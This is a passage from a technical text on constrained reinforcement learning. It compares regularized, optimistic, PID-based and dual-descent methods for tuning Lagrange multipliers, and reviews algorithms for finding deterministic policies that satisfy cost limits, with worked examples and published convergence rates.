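In the one-state example, dual descent jumps between extremes because every policy ties at the critical multiplier, while at any other multiplier only an extreme policy is best. A small reward for randomness removes the tie. The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For a policy that takes the risky action with probability $p$, it is

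$$\mathcal H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and largest for a fair coin. With an entropy weight of $\tau$, the Lagrangian becomes

$$p-\lambda(p-0.3)+\tau\,\mathcal H(p).$$

As a function of $p$, this is a curve with a single peak instead of a straight line. Setting its slope to zero gives the best response to any multiplier:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}}.$$

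With $\tau=0.1$, the best response falls smoothly from 0.73 at a multiplier of 0.9 to 0.27 at 1.1. It equals 0.3 at $\lambda=1+0.1\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx1.085$. At that multiplier, the only best response is the policy that exactly meets the limit, so the multiplier alone now determines the policy.

In larger problems, a policy's entropy is the expected total of $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ over an episode. Müller and colleagues point out that the entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so each multiplier again has a single best policy.

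The entropy term lowers the reward by at most $\tau H\ln A$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $A$ is the number of actions. For 100 steps, four actions and $\tau=0.01$, that is about 1.4, when the largest possible reward is 100. The policy also randomizes a little in every state, although an optimal policy needs only one extra action per limit. An action that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$ has $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ times the best action's probability. If $\Delta=0.5$, this factor is about 1 in 150 with $\tau=0.1$ and negligible with $\tau=0.01$.

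A very small weight, however, makes the policy highly sensitive to errors in the multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.01 too low, $p$ rises from 0.30 to 0.32 with $\tau=0.1$, but to 0.54 with $\tau=0.01$.

### Regularized updates

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, also add a term for the multiplier. The policy tries to raise, and the multiplier to lower,

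$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)+\tau\,\mathcal H(\pi)+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2.$$

They use the same weight for both terms, $\mu=\tau$. The updates, in the simpler form that Müller and colleagues use, are

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\tilde Q_k(s,a)\big),$$

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\min\Big\{\Lambda,\;\max\big\{0,\;(1-\eta\mu)\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big\}\Big\}.$$

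They differ from the vanilla scheme in two places. The first is $\tilde Q_k$, the expected total of $r-\lambda_kc-\tau\ln\pi_k$, which gives an action a larger bonus the less likely the policy is to choose it. This pulls the policy away from the extremes. The second is the factor $1-\eta\mu$, which shrinks the multiplier at each update, so old violations gradually lose their effect on it.

The leak has a price. Once the multiplier has settled, the excess cost must exactly replace what leaks away, which means

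$$J_c(\pi)-d=\mu\lambda.$$

With only the entropy term, the one-state example settles at $p=0.3$. Setting $\mu=0.1$ as well raises $p$ to about 0.40, a third above the limit.

The previous section gave a quantity that stays almost constant as the vanilla scheme circles around the solution. With the entropy term, and with 1.085 in place of 1 as the critical multiplier, that quantity decreases. For very small steps and no leak, the rate is

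$$\tau\,(p-0.3)\Big(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}\Big).$$

Both brackets have the same sign, so the quantity falls until $p$ reaches 0.3. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, small swings around the solution halve about every 175 updates, but without the entropy term they double about every 660 updates.

Ding and colleagues and Müller and colleagues track a similar distance in their proofs, but in many states at once. Ding and colleagues set $\tau$ proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and $\eta$ proportional to $\varepsilon^4$ to bring the last iterate within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit. Each update then shrinks the distance by a fraction of about $\varepsilon^6$, so training takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

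Ding and colleagues proved this for one limit and expected it to extend easily to several. Müller and colleagues found the extension harder, because the usual argument bounds the violation of each individual limit only when there is no regularization. They solved this by letting the cap $\Lambda$ grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but this makes the guaranteed rate much slower.

### Optimistic updates

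Another way to stop the circling is to anticipate it. The vanilla scheme circles because the policy and the multiplier each respond to where the other one was. An optimistic method first takes a trial step using the latest known cost, observes the cost at the trial point, and then takes the real step from the original position. Leaving out the floor and the cap, the multiplier follows

$$\lambda_k=\hat\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_{k-1})-d),\qquad \hat\lambda_{k+1}=\hat\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d),$$

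and the policy also takes a trial step and a real step. In the one-state example with $\eta=0.1$, small swings now halve about every 660 updates, the same rate at which they would otherwise double. That is slower than with an entropy weight of 0.1, but the method solves the original problem, so neither the reward nor the limit shifts.

Ding and colleagues prove that the optimistic method needs only on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ updates, but the bound includes a problem-dependent constant that can be very large. The proof also assumes that the process can start in any state and that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies.

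ReLOAD, the method that Moskovitz and colleagues used to find the kneeling walk, is also optimistic. Its convergence theorem covers problems with several limits but gives no convergence rate. According to Müller and colleagues, the theorem applies to a hypothetical version of ReLOAD whose updates nobody can compute efficiently. The evidence for the version engineers would run is therefore experimental.

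### Dual descent with entropy

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which solves the problem afresh at each multiplier. Their method, from October 2026, has three parts:

1. Update the policy $K$ times at the current multiplier, with an entropy term and starting from the previous policy.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update the multiplier, with or without a leak.
3. After the last multiplier update, solve the problem once more at the final multiplier and install the resulting policy.

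The last part works because the entropy term gives each multiplier a unique best policy. Without that term, solving at the final multiplier could return either extreme.

If the updates in part 1 continue until the policy is nearly a best response, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ policy updates without the leak and $1/\varepsilon^2$ with it. The leak helps because errors in earlier updates fade instead of adding up.

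With $K=1$, the method becomes an ordinary primal-dual loop. Lu and colleagues show that one update can be enough because the multiplier moves only slightly each time, so the previous policy is already close to the new best response. Near the best response, each policy update roughly squares the remaining error, up to a constant. If training also starts with an accurate solution for the first multiplier, the method needs on the order of

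$$1/\varepsilon^{\,2+3/2^K}$$

updates. The exponent is 3.5 for $K=1$, 2.75 for $K=2$ and about 2.4 for $K=3$.

### What the rates mean

The table shows the published rates without logarithmic factors. The third column gives the factor by which the number of updates grows when the permitted error halves.

| Method | Updates for error $\varepsilon$ | Growth when $\varepsilon$ halves | Limits | Main restrictions |
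| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and colleagues, regularized | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 | Several | Episodes of fixed length |
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | 64 | One | Must keep every action's probability above a floor |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Close to 1 for small $\varepsilon$ | One | Unique optimal visits, every state a possible start, unknown constant |
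| Moskovitz and colleagues, optimistic | Not given | Not given | Several | Theorem covers a hypothetical version |
| Lu and colleagues, nearly exact best responses | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 | Several | Many policy updates per multiplier |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | 32 | Several | Small multiplier steps |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop with accurate start | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 | Several | Accurate solution for the first multiplier |

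For primal-dual methods that allow several limits and do not require every state to be a possible start, the exponent has fallen from 10 to 3.5 since 2024. The two rates are not for exactly the same problem, though, because Müller and colleagues study episodes with a fixed number of steps, while Lu and colleagues study discounted problems that never end.

Lu and colleagues list Ding and colleagues' regularized method among those that need every state to be a possible starting state. Ding and colleagues, however, present the absence of this requirement as an advantage of their method, and their theorem does not include it.

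All these rates assume that the policy is stored as a table and that $Q$ and $J_c$ are known exactly. Both Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues extend their results to policies built from a fixed set of features, if the features can represent the values accurately enough. For a final error of $\varepsilon$, the representation error must be on the order of $\varepsilon^8$ in the older result and $\varepsilon^4$ in the newer one, though the two groups measure this error differently. Neither extension covers general neural networks, so an engineer can train one with these methods but without the guarantee.

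### Tests on small problems

Müller and colleagues compared the regularized and vanilla schemes on the random problem from the previous section, which has five states, five actions and five steps. They made the reward and the constraint conflict by setting the quantity the constraint protects to one minus the reward, plus a little noise. Each algorithm had to learn the transitions as it ran. The researchers tried six settings per algorithm and reported the best, averaged over five runs.

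The regularized scheme's oscillations died out, and its strong regret flattened. Unlike the learning rate, the regularization weight changed the size of the swings.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Müller and colleagues prove that strong regret grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes. If it grew that fast, halving the average violation would take roughly 16,000 times as many episodes. They chose the experiment's settings by trial because the theorem's settings would have needed very many episodes to show any benefit.

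Lu and colleagues saw an ordinary primal-dual method oscillate on a problem with one state and two actions that exactly matches the one-state example. Their own method settled, using 950 single updates and then 50 more to solve for the final policy. With their weights of $\tau=\mu=0.01$, the leak should leave $p$ at about 0.31, slightly above the limit.

They then compared six methods on two grid problems, including their own, ReLOAD, and the regularized methods of Ding and colleagues and of Müller and colleagues. In one problem, an agent walks past a chasm. In the other, it descends toward a treasure past two landmines, and its expected discounted number of landmine hits is limited to about 0.01. Their method came closest to the best reward and the limit in the fewest updates, without oscillating.

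In most cases, Lu and colleagues tuned the competing methods at least as thoroughly as their own, trying up to 75 settings against four. But for each method they reported the setting with the best final reward among those whose final policy exceeded the limit by at most 0.001. An engineer who has to choose a setting in advance may do worse. Every state was a possible start in these problems. The new theory does not require this condition, but the tests do not show what happens without it.

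### PID control of the multiplier

Engineers who train neural networks more often change only the multiplier update. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the usual update is what control engineers call integral control. The multiplier is a running sum of past excess costs, so it keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to the limit, and it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. They added two terms. If $e_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ is the current excess, the multiplier becomes

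$$\lambda_k=\max\Big\{0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big\}.$$

The proportional term, with gain $K_P$, raises the Lagrange multiplier immediately when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term responds to the trend in the cost, so it can act early, but it can also make training unstable. Neither term changes the solution, because both are zero once the cost stays at the limit.

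In the one-state example, adding a proportional term with $K_P=1$ to the vanilla scheme with $\eta=0.1$ makes small swings shrink by half about every 73 updates, and $p$ still settles at 0.3. PID control relies on a policy that changes gradually, so the term cannot help dual descent without entropy, where the best response is always an extreme policy unless the multiplier is exactly at the value where the policies tie.

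On a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, Stooke and colleagues showed that the cost swings shrank and violations became much rarer. They left a rigorous analysis of the added terms to later work. When Ding and colleagues tested PID control, it barely oscillated but earned far less reward than their own methods, so a steady cost curve doesn't prove that a policy is good.

According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the multiplier oscillates if the proportional gain is too large, and it overreacts to noise in the measured costs if the derivative gain is too large.

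Later methods try to reduce this dependence on tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds a running estimate of the disturbances that changes in the policy cause, and proves that PID control is a special case of the resulting update. It also replaces the fixed limit with a gradually tightening one. If the cost starts at 100 and is not yet changing, and the final limit is 25, the temporary limit is

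$$25+75\,(1+ct)\,e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ sets the speed. It is still about 55 at $ct=2$ and reaches 28 at $ct=5$. The paper reports up to 74% fewer violations than earlier methods, though that is its best case. A temporary limit above the real one is harmless in a simulator, but would permit violations if the robot learned on the warehouse floor.

*Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) updates the running sum with the difference between the multiplier in force and the stored one, rather than with the raw excess.

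### Training to a tighter limit

None of these methods reaches the limit exactly in finite time, so the last iterate may end slightly above it. Training to a lower limit compensates for this error. In the one-state example with $\tau=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the leak adds $0.01\times1.085\approx0.011$ to the cost at the desired solution, so training to a limit of 0.289 gives $p=0.3$.

Ding and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors, tightening the limit by a suitable amount lets the last iterate of either of their methods meet the original limit, with a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Müller and colleagues describe the same tightening for learning in an unknown environment. The share of episodes whose policy exceeds the limit then tends to zero, but some violations during learning are unavoidable because a learner cannot know that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it.

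The reward lost to a margin is the multiplier times the size of the margin. In the warehouse, the multiplier is 20 per hard stop, so lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.08 reduces the reward of 14 by $20\times0.02=0.4$. The tightened limit must also remain achievable. If the safest available policy had an expected cost of 0.09, no policy could meet a limit of 0.08, and the multiplier would rise to its cap.

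The margin needed for testing is often larger than the margin needed for training error. Suppose the engineer must show with 95% confidence that the one-state policy's expected cost is at most 0.3, and wants a 95% chance of passing. The policy then needs a true cost of about 0.255 with 1,000 test episodes, or about 0.285 with 10,000. Because reward equals cost in this example, these margins reduce the reward by about 15% and 5%.

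### Keeping the multiplier during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues doubt that training should aim for a single fixed policy. Their counterexample is the three-region monitoring problem from the previous section, in which the agent must leave the central region after one step but can stay in a monitored region indefinitely.

Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the penalties for being away from the two monitored regions. If both are below 1, the best response is to return to the center as often as possible. If the larger one is above 1, the best response is to stay forever in the region with the larger penalty. If both are 1, every policy ties. The best policy for the constrained problem tosses a fair coin at every step, so no pair of penalties makes it the only best response.

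An entropy term would resolve this case. When both multipliers are 1, all policies score the same, so the entropy term selects the most random one, which is the fair coin. The counterexample is therefore a strong argument against plain multipliers but a weaker one against the regularized methods above.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead treat the multipliers as part of the state and keep updating them after training, so that the long-run average of a single run meets the limit. In one test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

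A finite run can still exceed its limit, mainly because the multiplier starts at zero. An operator who knows the critical multiplier from training could start it at that value instead. In the one-state example with $\eta=0.1$, the total excess would then never exceed 0.7, which is less than the cost of one risky episode. Three episodes in ten would still have a cost of 1.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply a related idea to processes that run without restarting, in an environment that the learner does not know. Their state carries the accumulated excess cost $z$ instead of a multiplier. Each step's reward changes by $\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')$, where $z'$ is the excess after the step and

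$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0,&z\le0,\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W),&0<z\le W,\\ \Lambda(z-W/2),&z>W.\end{cases}$$

The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the penalty per unit of further cost. It is zero while the run is within its allowance, then rises in proportion to the excess until it reaches its maximum, $\Lambda$, at an excess of $W$. $\Lambda$ is set to 2 divided by the slack of some safe policy, and $W=\sqrt T$ for a run of $T$ steps. With 10,000 steps and a slack of 0.1, $\Lambda$ is 20 and $W$ is 100, so an accumulated excess of 50 gives a penalty of 10 per unit.

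The changes in reward cancel from step to step, so over the whole run they add up to $-\Phi$ of the final excess. The learner can thus solve an ordinary problem with no limits and a fixed rule for rewards. Yu, Bae and Lee prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the total excess cost grow no faster than about $\sqrt T$. Earlier algorithms with this rate either could not run efficiently or needed stronger assumptions about the process. In ten simulated runs of 32,000 steps, both quantities grew more slowly than the number of steps, whereas two of the competing algorithms accumulated excess cost at a constant rate.

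This guarantee applies to a single run, so a company with one machine can use it without averaging over many machines. But it is weak for short runs. One factor in the bound is the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With ten states and five actions, this factor is 500, so even if all other factors were 1, the bound would allow a violation at every step for the first 250,000 steps. The algorithm also requires the run length, the cost function and the available slack in advance.

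Good behavior early in a run can offset bad behavior later. Because $\Phi$ is zero for all negative $z$, a machine that has stayed far below its limit for a month can incur high costs without penalty until it has used up the surplus. The multiplier of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues limits this offsetting because it cannot fall below zero, so any surplus after it reaches zero does not count. Neither method limits the cost on a particular day.

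### One policy with an average guarantee

The regularized and optimistic methods and PID control all aim for a single policy whose expected cost is near the limit. Every copy of that policy has the same expected cost, so no vehicle in a fleet is permanently assigned a much riskier policy than the others. The expected cost is averaged over the policy's random choices of action, and removing this randomness creates a different policy. With $p=0.3$, always taking the likelier action would earn nothing. Under a limit of 0.6, always taking the likelier action would turn the best policy into one that takes the risky action in every episode.

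The cost still varies as much between episodes as before. The one-state policy with $p=0.3$ incurs a cost of 1 in 30% of episodes, just as a mixture of dual descent's iterates does when a new iterate is drawn for each episode.

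## Finding a deterministic policy that meets the limit

Regularized training yields a single policy, but that policy still chooses its actions at random, which some operators cannot accept. Schmalz and Trevizan list several reasons. Aviation regulations may not permit a flight plan that depends on chance, and random treatment decisions raise ethical problems in medicine. Agents that work together struggle to coordinate if each one randomizes. Random choices are also hard to explain afterwards, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

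Some of these reasons do not justify giving up reward. Agents can coordinate by sharing one random draw, as in the team example in Section 4. An operator can record every draw so that investigators can reproduce each decision. But a record does not satisfy a rule that forbids randomizing, or a patient who asks why someone in the same condition received a different treatment.

Safety alone is a weaker reason than it seems, because chance in the environment remains, as Tetteh and Fleming's tests without random actions showed.

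### Shortcuts that break a limit

On the trip from A to B in Section 3, the best policy travels slowly with probability 0.6 and fast otherwise. Always taking the likelier action, slow travel, would make the policy deterministic, but it takes 7 units of time against a limit of 5. Drawing one of the two speeds and keeping it does not work either, because fast travel uses 9 units of fuel against a limit of 5. The only deterministic choice within both limits is medium speed, which the mixture never uses and which has a cost of 7 instead of 2.6.

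Adjusting the multipliers is a better shortcut, but it can also fail. At the optimal multipliers, 0 per unit of fuel and 0.8 per unit of time, slow and fast tie at a penalized cost of 6.6, while medium's is 10.2. Medium does have the lowest penalized cost at much higher multipliers, such as 5.75 per unit of fuel and 10 per unit of time, where its total is 75.75 and the other two speeds' is 76.75.

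If medium speed took 4.8 units of time instead of 4, it would still be the only deterministic choice within both limits, but no penalties would give it the lowest score. An equal mixture of slow and fast has a cost of 3, uses 5 units of fuel and takes 4.5 units of time. The mixture has a lower cost than medium, uses no more fuel and takes less time, so at any penalties either slow or fast has a lower score than medium.

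Schmalz and Trevizan call a problem "linearisable" if some set of penalties leads to a policy within the limits, and "interesting" if none does. With a single limit, a high enough penalty always leads to a policy within it, if one exists, but that policy may be far from the best one.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Computers can find the best stochastic policy efficiently by solving a linear program. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Schmalz and Trevizan credit this result to a 2000 paper by Feinberg, which links the problem to Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, and deciding whether a map has one is a classic hard problem.

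A map with five towns shows the link. Each step follows a road to the next town, each visit to the home town earns 1 and costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A deterministic policy that returns home every $k$ steps makes

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9^k}$$

discounted visits there. This is 2.91 for a round trip of four steps and 2.44 for one of five. A policy that never returns makes one visit. If the cost limit is exactly the value for five steps, a deterministic policy can use up the limit only by visiting all five towns before it returns. Finding the best deterministic policy therefore reveals whether the map has a Hamiltonian cycle. A stochastic policy avoids the puzzle, because it can reach the same total by mixing shorter round trips with routes that never return.

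With two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is hard. Suppose a policy must charge each of a series of bills to one of two accounts, and each account may pay at most half the total. A deterministic policy has to divide the bills into two groups with equal sums, which is another classic hard problem. A policy that tosses a fair coin for each bill meets both limits in expectation.

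### The mixed-integer program

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Dolgov and Durfee proposed an exact method in 2005. They took the linear program over occupancy measures from Section 2 and added a switch $\Delta(s,a)$ for each action in each state:

$$\sum_a\Delta(s,a)\le1,\qquad \mu(s,a)\le M\,\Delta(s,a),\qquad \Delta(s,a)\in\{0,1\}.$$

At most one switch per state can be on, and an action whose switch is off receives no visits. Because some variables must be whole numbers, this is a mixed-integer program, which standard software can solve, though possibly very slowly.

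The constant $M$ is hard to choose. It must be at least as large as the number of visits that the best policy makes to any state. If $M$ is too small, the program excludes the best policy and may have no solution. When it has none, the user cannot tell whether the limits are impossible to meet or $M$ is too small. If $M$ is too large, the solver slows down and rounding errors matter. For example, if the solver treats a switch value of 0.000001 as zero and $M$ is a million, an action that is supposedly off can still receive one visit, so the policy is no longer deterministic.

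In a discounted problem, all visits together add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is therefore a safe value for $M$. Schmalz and Trevizan study problems without a discount, in which an episode ends when the process reaches a goal. Some policies there never reach the goal, so visits can grow without bound. For deterministic policies that do reach it, they prove that no action receives more than

$$p_{\min}^{-n}$$

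expected visits, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ is the number of states other than goals. The bound is exact for a chain in which each step advances with probability $p_{\min}$ and otherwise returns to the start. But with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, it is already ten billion, so it is of little practical use.

Their practical remedy is to start with a small $M$ and repeatedly multiply it, for example by ten, until the program finds a policy. If that policy costs $U$ and every action costs at least $g$, the best policy takes at most $U/g$ actions on average. If $U/g$ is larger than the current $M$, solving once more with $M=U/g$ therefore gives the best deterministic policy. The procedure never stops if no policy meets the limits. Some solvers also let users specify directly that at most one variable in a group may be positive, which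 makes $M$ unnecessary.

### Searching only part of the problem

The program has a variable for every action in every state, so it becomes too large for many planning problems. The algorithm i2-dual-det, also by Schmalz and Trevizan, usually explores only some of the states:

1. Start with the initial state, and use a lower bound for the cost of continuing from any state that is still unexplored.
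2. Find the best deterministic policy for the explored part, counting these lower bounds as final costs.
3. Explore the new states that this policy reaches, and repeat until it reaches no unexplored state.

The final policy is optimal because the lower bounds never overstate a cost, and even under these optimistic estimates, no policy that leads into unexplored states looked better.

Most intermediate solutions need not be exact. The algorithm can allow randomized policies in early rounds, or stop the solver before it has proved a solution optimal. In preliminary tests on 45 problem instances, versions with these shortcuts solved between 39 and 45, while versions without them solved 23.

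Schmalz and Trevizan compared their algorithm with the plain program and with LAny, a 2023 method by Hong and Williams. LAny searches for the best multipliers, then lists policies in order of penalized cost until no remaining policy can beat the best acceptable one found so far. Each problem had 30 instances, and each method had 30 minutes per instance. The table shows how many instances each method solved and its average time on them. The results for i2-dual-det are for the version without $M$.

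| Problem | Plain program | LAny | i2-dual-det |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One elevator, four passengers | 30 (10 s) | 10 (14 s) | 30 (69 s) |
| Car with flat tires, short route, 2 limits | 30 (372 s) | 30 (349 s) | 30 (30 s) |
| Car with flat tires, long route, 6 limits | 0 | 0 | 28 (1,282 s) |
| Printer with strict limits | 0 | 0 | 30 (17 s) |
| Printer with limits that never bind | 0 | 30 (21 s) | 0 |
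| Drone rescue on a 5-by-5 grid, 1 limit | 0 | 30 (229 s) | 0 |

LAny does well when the limits hardly matter or when there is only one, and i2-dual-det does well when several limits conflict. The car problem shows why ties are hard for methods based on multipliers. For some multipliers, an acceptable policy is among the best, but many unacceptable policies tie with it, and LAny has to go through them one at a time. Schmalz and Trevizan designed the car problem, so it may favor their method. The printer results, which come from an older test problem, agree with the car results.

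The methods also differ when no acceptable policy exists. On a small block-stacking problem with impossible limits, i2-dual-det proved within a second that there was no solution. After half an hour, LAny had examined 3,000 policies without reaching an answer. An engineer who sets the limits by trial and error will often face this case.

### Approximation by promised rewards

McMahan showed that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time when there is one limit and episodes have a fixed length. This settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

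His method seeks the lowest cost for each level of reward, rather than the highest reward within the cost limit. The method has to round numbers to be fast, and this reversal lets it round rewards, which loses only a little reward. Rounding costs could produce a policy that breaks the limit.

**Adding the demanded reward to the state.** The policy keeps track of a demand $v$, the expected reward it still has to deliver. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, it also sets a new demand $v_{s'}$ for every possible next state $s'$, such that

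$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v.$$

In the warehouse example from Section 1, suppose that after the first trip a lamp in the hall is green or red with equal probability, and that the lamp has no effect on the risk. The robot can then meet a demand of 14. It takes the long aisle first and earns 6, then faces a demand of 10 if the lamp is green and 6 if it is red. The total is $6+\tfrac12\times10+\tfrac12\times6=14$. The robot meets the demand of 10 by taking the short aisle and the demand of 6 by taking the long one. Its expected number of hard stops is $\tfrac12\times0.2=0.1$, which equals the limit.

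This deterministic policy earns as much as the best randomized one because it can act differently on the two trips and after different signals. McMahan's policies depend on the remaining demand as well as on the state, so they have a form of memory that policies from the mixed-integer program lack.

The method uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the episode to compute the lowest expected cost for every state and demand. This is difficult because each action also includes a list of future demands, one for each possible next state. With 20 possible next states and 100 possible demands, there are $100^{20}$ lists. Choosing among them is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

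McMahan borrows a standard technique for that problem. The method goes through the next states one at a time, adding up the rewards promised so far, weighted by the transition probabilities. For each partial sum, it keeps only the lowest-cost choice, so it never has to compare complete lists.

**Rounding.** There may still be exponentially many partial sums and demands. The method therefore rounds them down to multiples of

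$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ the number of states. The errors add up over both steps and next states, which is why $\delta$ must be so much smaller than the permitted loss $\varepsilon$. For 10 steps, 20 states and a permitted loss of 0.5, $\delta$ is about 0.0024. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, each state then has about 8,400 possible demands.

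Finally, the method picks the highest demand whose lowest cost is within the limit. The resulting policy meets the cost limit exactly, and its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any deterministic policy can achieve within that limit. If no policy meets the limit, the method reports this. Rounding demands down makes them easier to satisfy, so it never excludes an acceptable policy.

The running time is of the order

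$$\frac{H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward in absolute value. Halving the permitted loss thus takes eight times as long. In the example with 10 steps and 20 states, the formula gives about $10^{15}$ operations for four actions. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the main value of the result is the proof that efficient approximation is possible. For an actual planning problem, an engineer would probably try the mixed-integer program or i2-dual-det first. All of these methods need a known model of the environment.

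### Several limits with a small excess

The trip from A to B has two limits, so McMahan's first method does not apply to it. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a method that handles several expected-cost limits at once. It also handles limits on the probability that an episode's cost is too high, and combinations of different kinds of limit.

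The state now includes a remaining budget for each cost instead of a demand for reward. After each action, the policy divides the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the warehouse with the lamp, it would start with a budget of 0.1 hard stops, use none of it on the first trip, and assign 0.2 to the green lamp and 0 to the red one, which still averages 0.1.

The method rounds budgets up, so it never excludes the best policy. The policy it finds has at least as much reward as the best deterministic policy within the limits, but each cost may exceed its limit by up to $\varepsilon$. A fast algorithm must allow some excess, because finding any acceptable policy is NP-hard with two limits. The running time also rises steeply with the number of limits. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 8 with one limit, 64 with two and 512 with three. McMahan proves that finding even an approximately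 acceptable policy is NP-hard when the number of limits grows with the size of the problem.

Tightening the limits by $\varepsilon$ in advance, as in Section 5, would compensate for the excess, but even a tiny margin can rule out the only acceptable deterministic policy. Medium speed uses exactly 5 units of fuel, so if the engineer lowers the fuel limit to 4.99, no acceptable deterministic policy is left. It is better to run the algorithm with the original limits and compute the exact costs of the policy it returns, which may be acceptable.

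### Training with noise and deploying without it

Robots often have continuous actions, such as the torque at a joint, and their engineers may not have a model to plan with. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add noise to a deterministic policy $f_\theta$ during training so that it can explore, and switch the noise off before deployment. They study two ways of adding it:

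- Action noise changes every action separately, so the robot does $f_\theta(s_t)+\epsilon_t$ at step $t$.
- Parameter noise changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ once before an episode, after which the robot follows the altered deterministic policy to the end. In the terms used here, this is a mixture policy with a new draw for each episode.

Training is primal-dual, with a leak in the multiplier like the one in Section 5 but no reward for entropy, and it can handle several limits.

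Switching off the noise changes the expected reward and each expected cost by at most

$$L\,\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ is the number of action dimensions or parameters that receive it. The constant $L$ measures how strongly the expected totals respond to a change in the actions or parameters. For action noise, it also grows with the length of the episode. With $L=5$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $d=4$, the change is at most 1, so an engineer with a cost limit of 25 could train to a limit of 24.

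Removing the noise from a policy can raise or lower its cost. If an action $a$ costs $a^2$, zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$ raises the average cost to $a^2+\sigma^2$, so removing the noise lowers it. But if a policy steers a robot straight at a narrow obstacle, noise would make the robot miss it in some episodes, and without noise the robot would hit it in every episode.

Montenegro and colleagues also prove that the last iterate converges, under strong assumptions. Expected costs must change smoothly with the policy, and training must not get stuck at poor solutions. Both the noisy and the noise-free problem must have a saddle point, a policy and multipliers that are each a best response to the other. For the noise-free problem, a saddle point rules out a duality gap among deterministic policies, so the assumption fails for the trip, where the gap is $7-2.6=4.4$. The assumption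 is more plausible for a robot that can adjust its speed or route gradually, like the vehicle that Ono and colleagues steered past obstacles.

Less noise makes the deployed policy more accurate, but it slows training because the gradient estimates become less reliable. Reaching a target error of $\varepsilon$ takes between $1/\varepsilon^4$ and $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples for the noisy policy and between $1/\varepsilon^6$ and $1/\varepsilon^8$ for the deterministic one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with the extra samples, a constant remains in the theorem's bound, because the bound includes the noise multiplied by the cap on the multipliers, and the cap grows as fast as the noise shrinks. Making the noise proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ would remove this constant, but would multiply the number of samples by another $1/\varepsilon^2$.

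In experiments, switching off the noise mostly left costs unchanged or lowered them. On a grid task, reward and cost barely changed. On a simple control task with a limit on the cost of the actions, removing action noise clearly lowered the cost, and the deterministic policies consistently met the limit. On a simulated robot that controlled its velocity and acceleration, the deterministic policies violated the limit less than the noisy ones, especially after training with parameter noise.

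Montenegro and colleagues then varied the noise in experiments with a simulated swimmer and a simulated one-legged hopper, where the cost was the energy used for control. The difference in cost between the noisy and noise-free policies grew as the noise increased. An intermediate amount of noise produced the best deterministic policy within the limit, because too little noise can slow learning and too much makes the noisy training policy a poor predictor of how the noise-free policy will perform when deployed.

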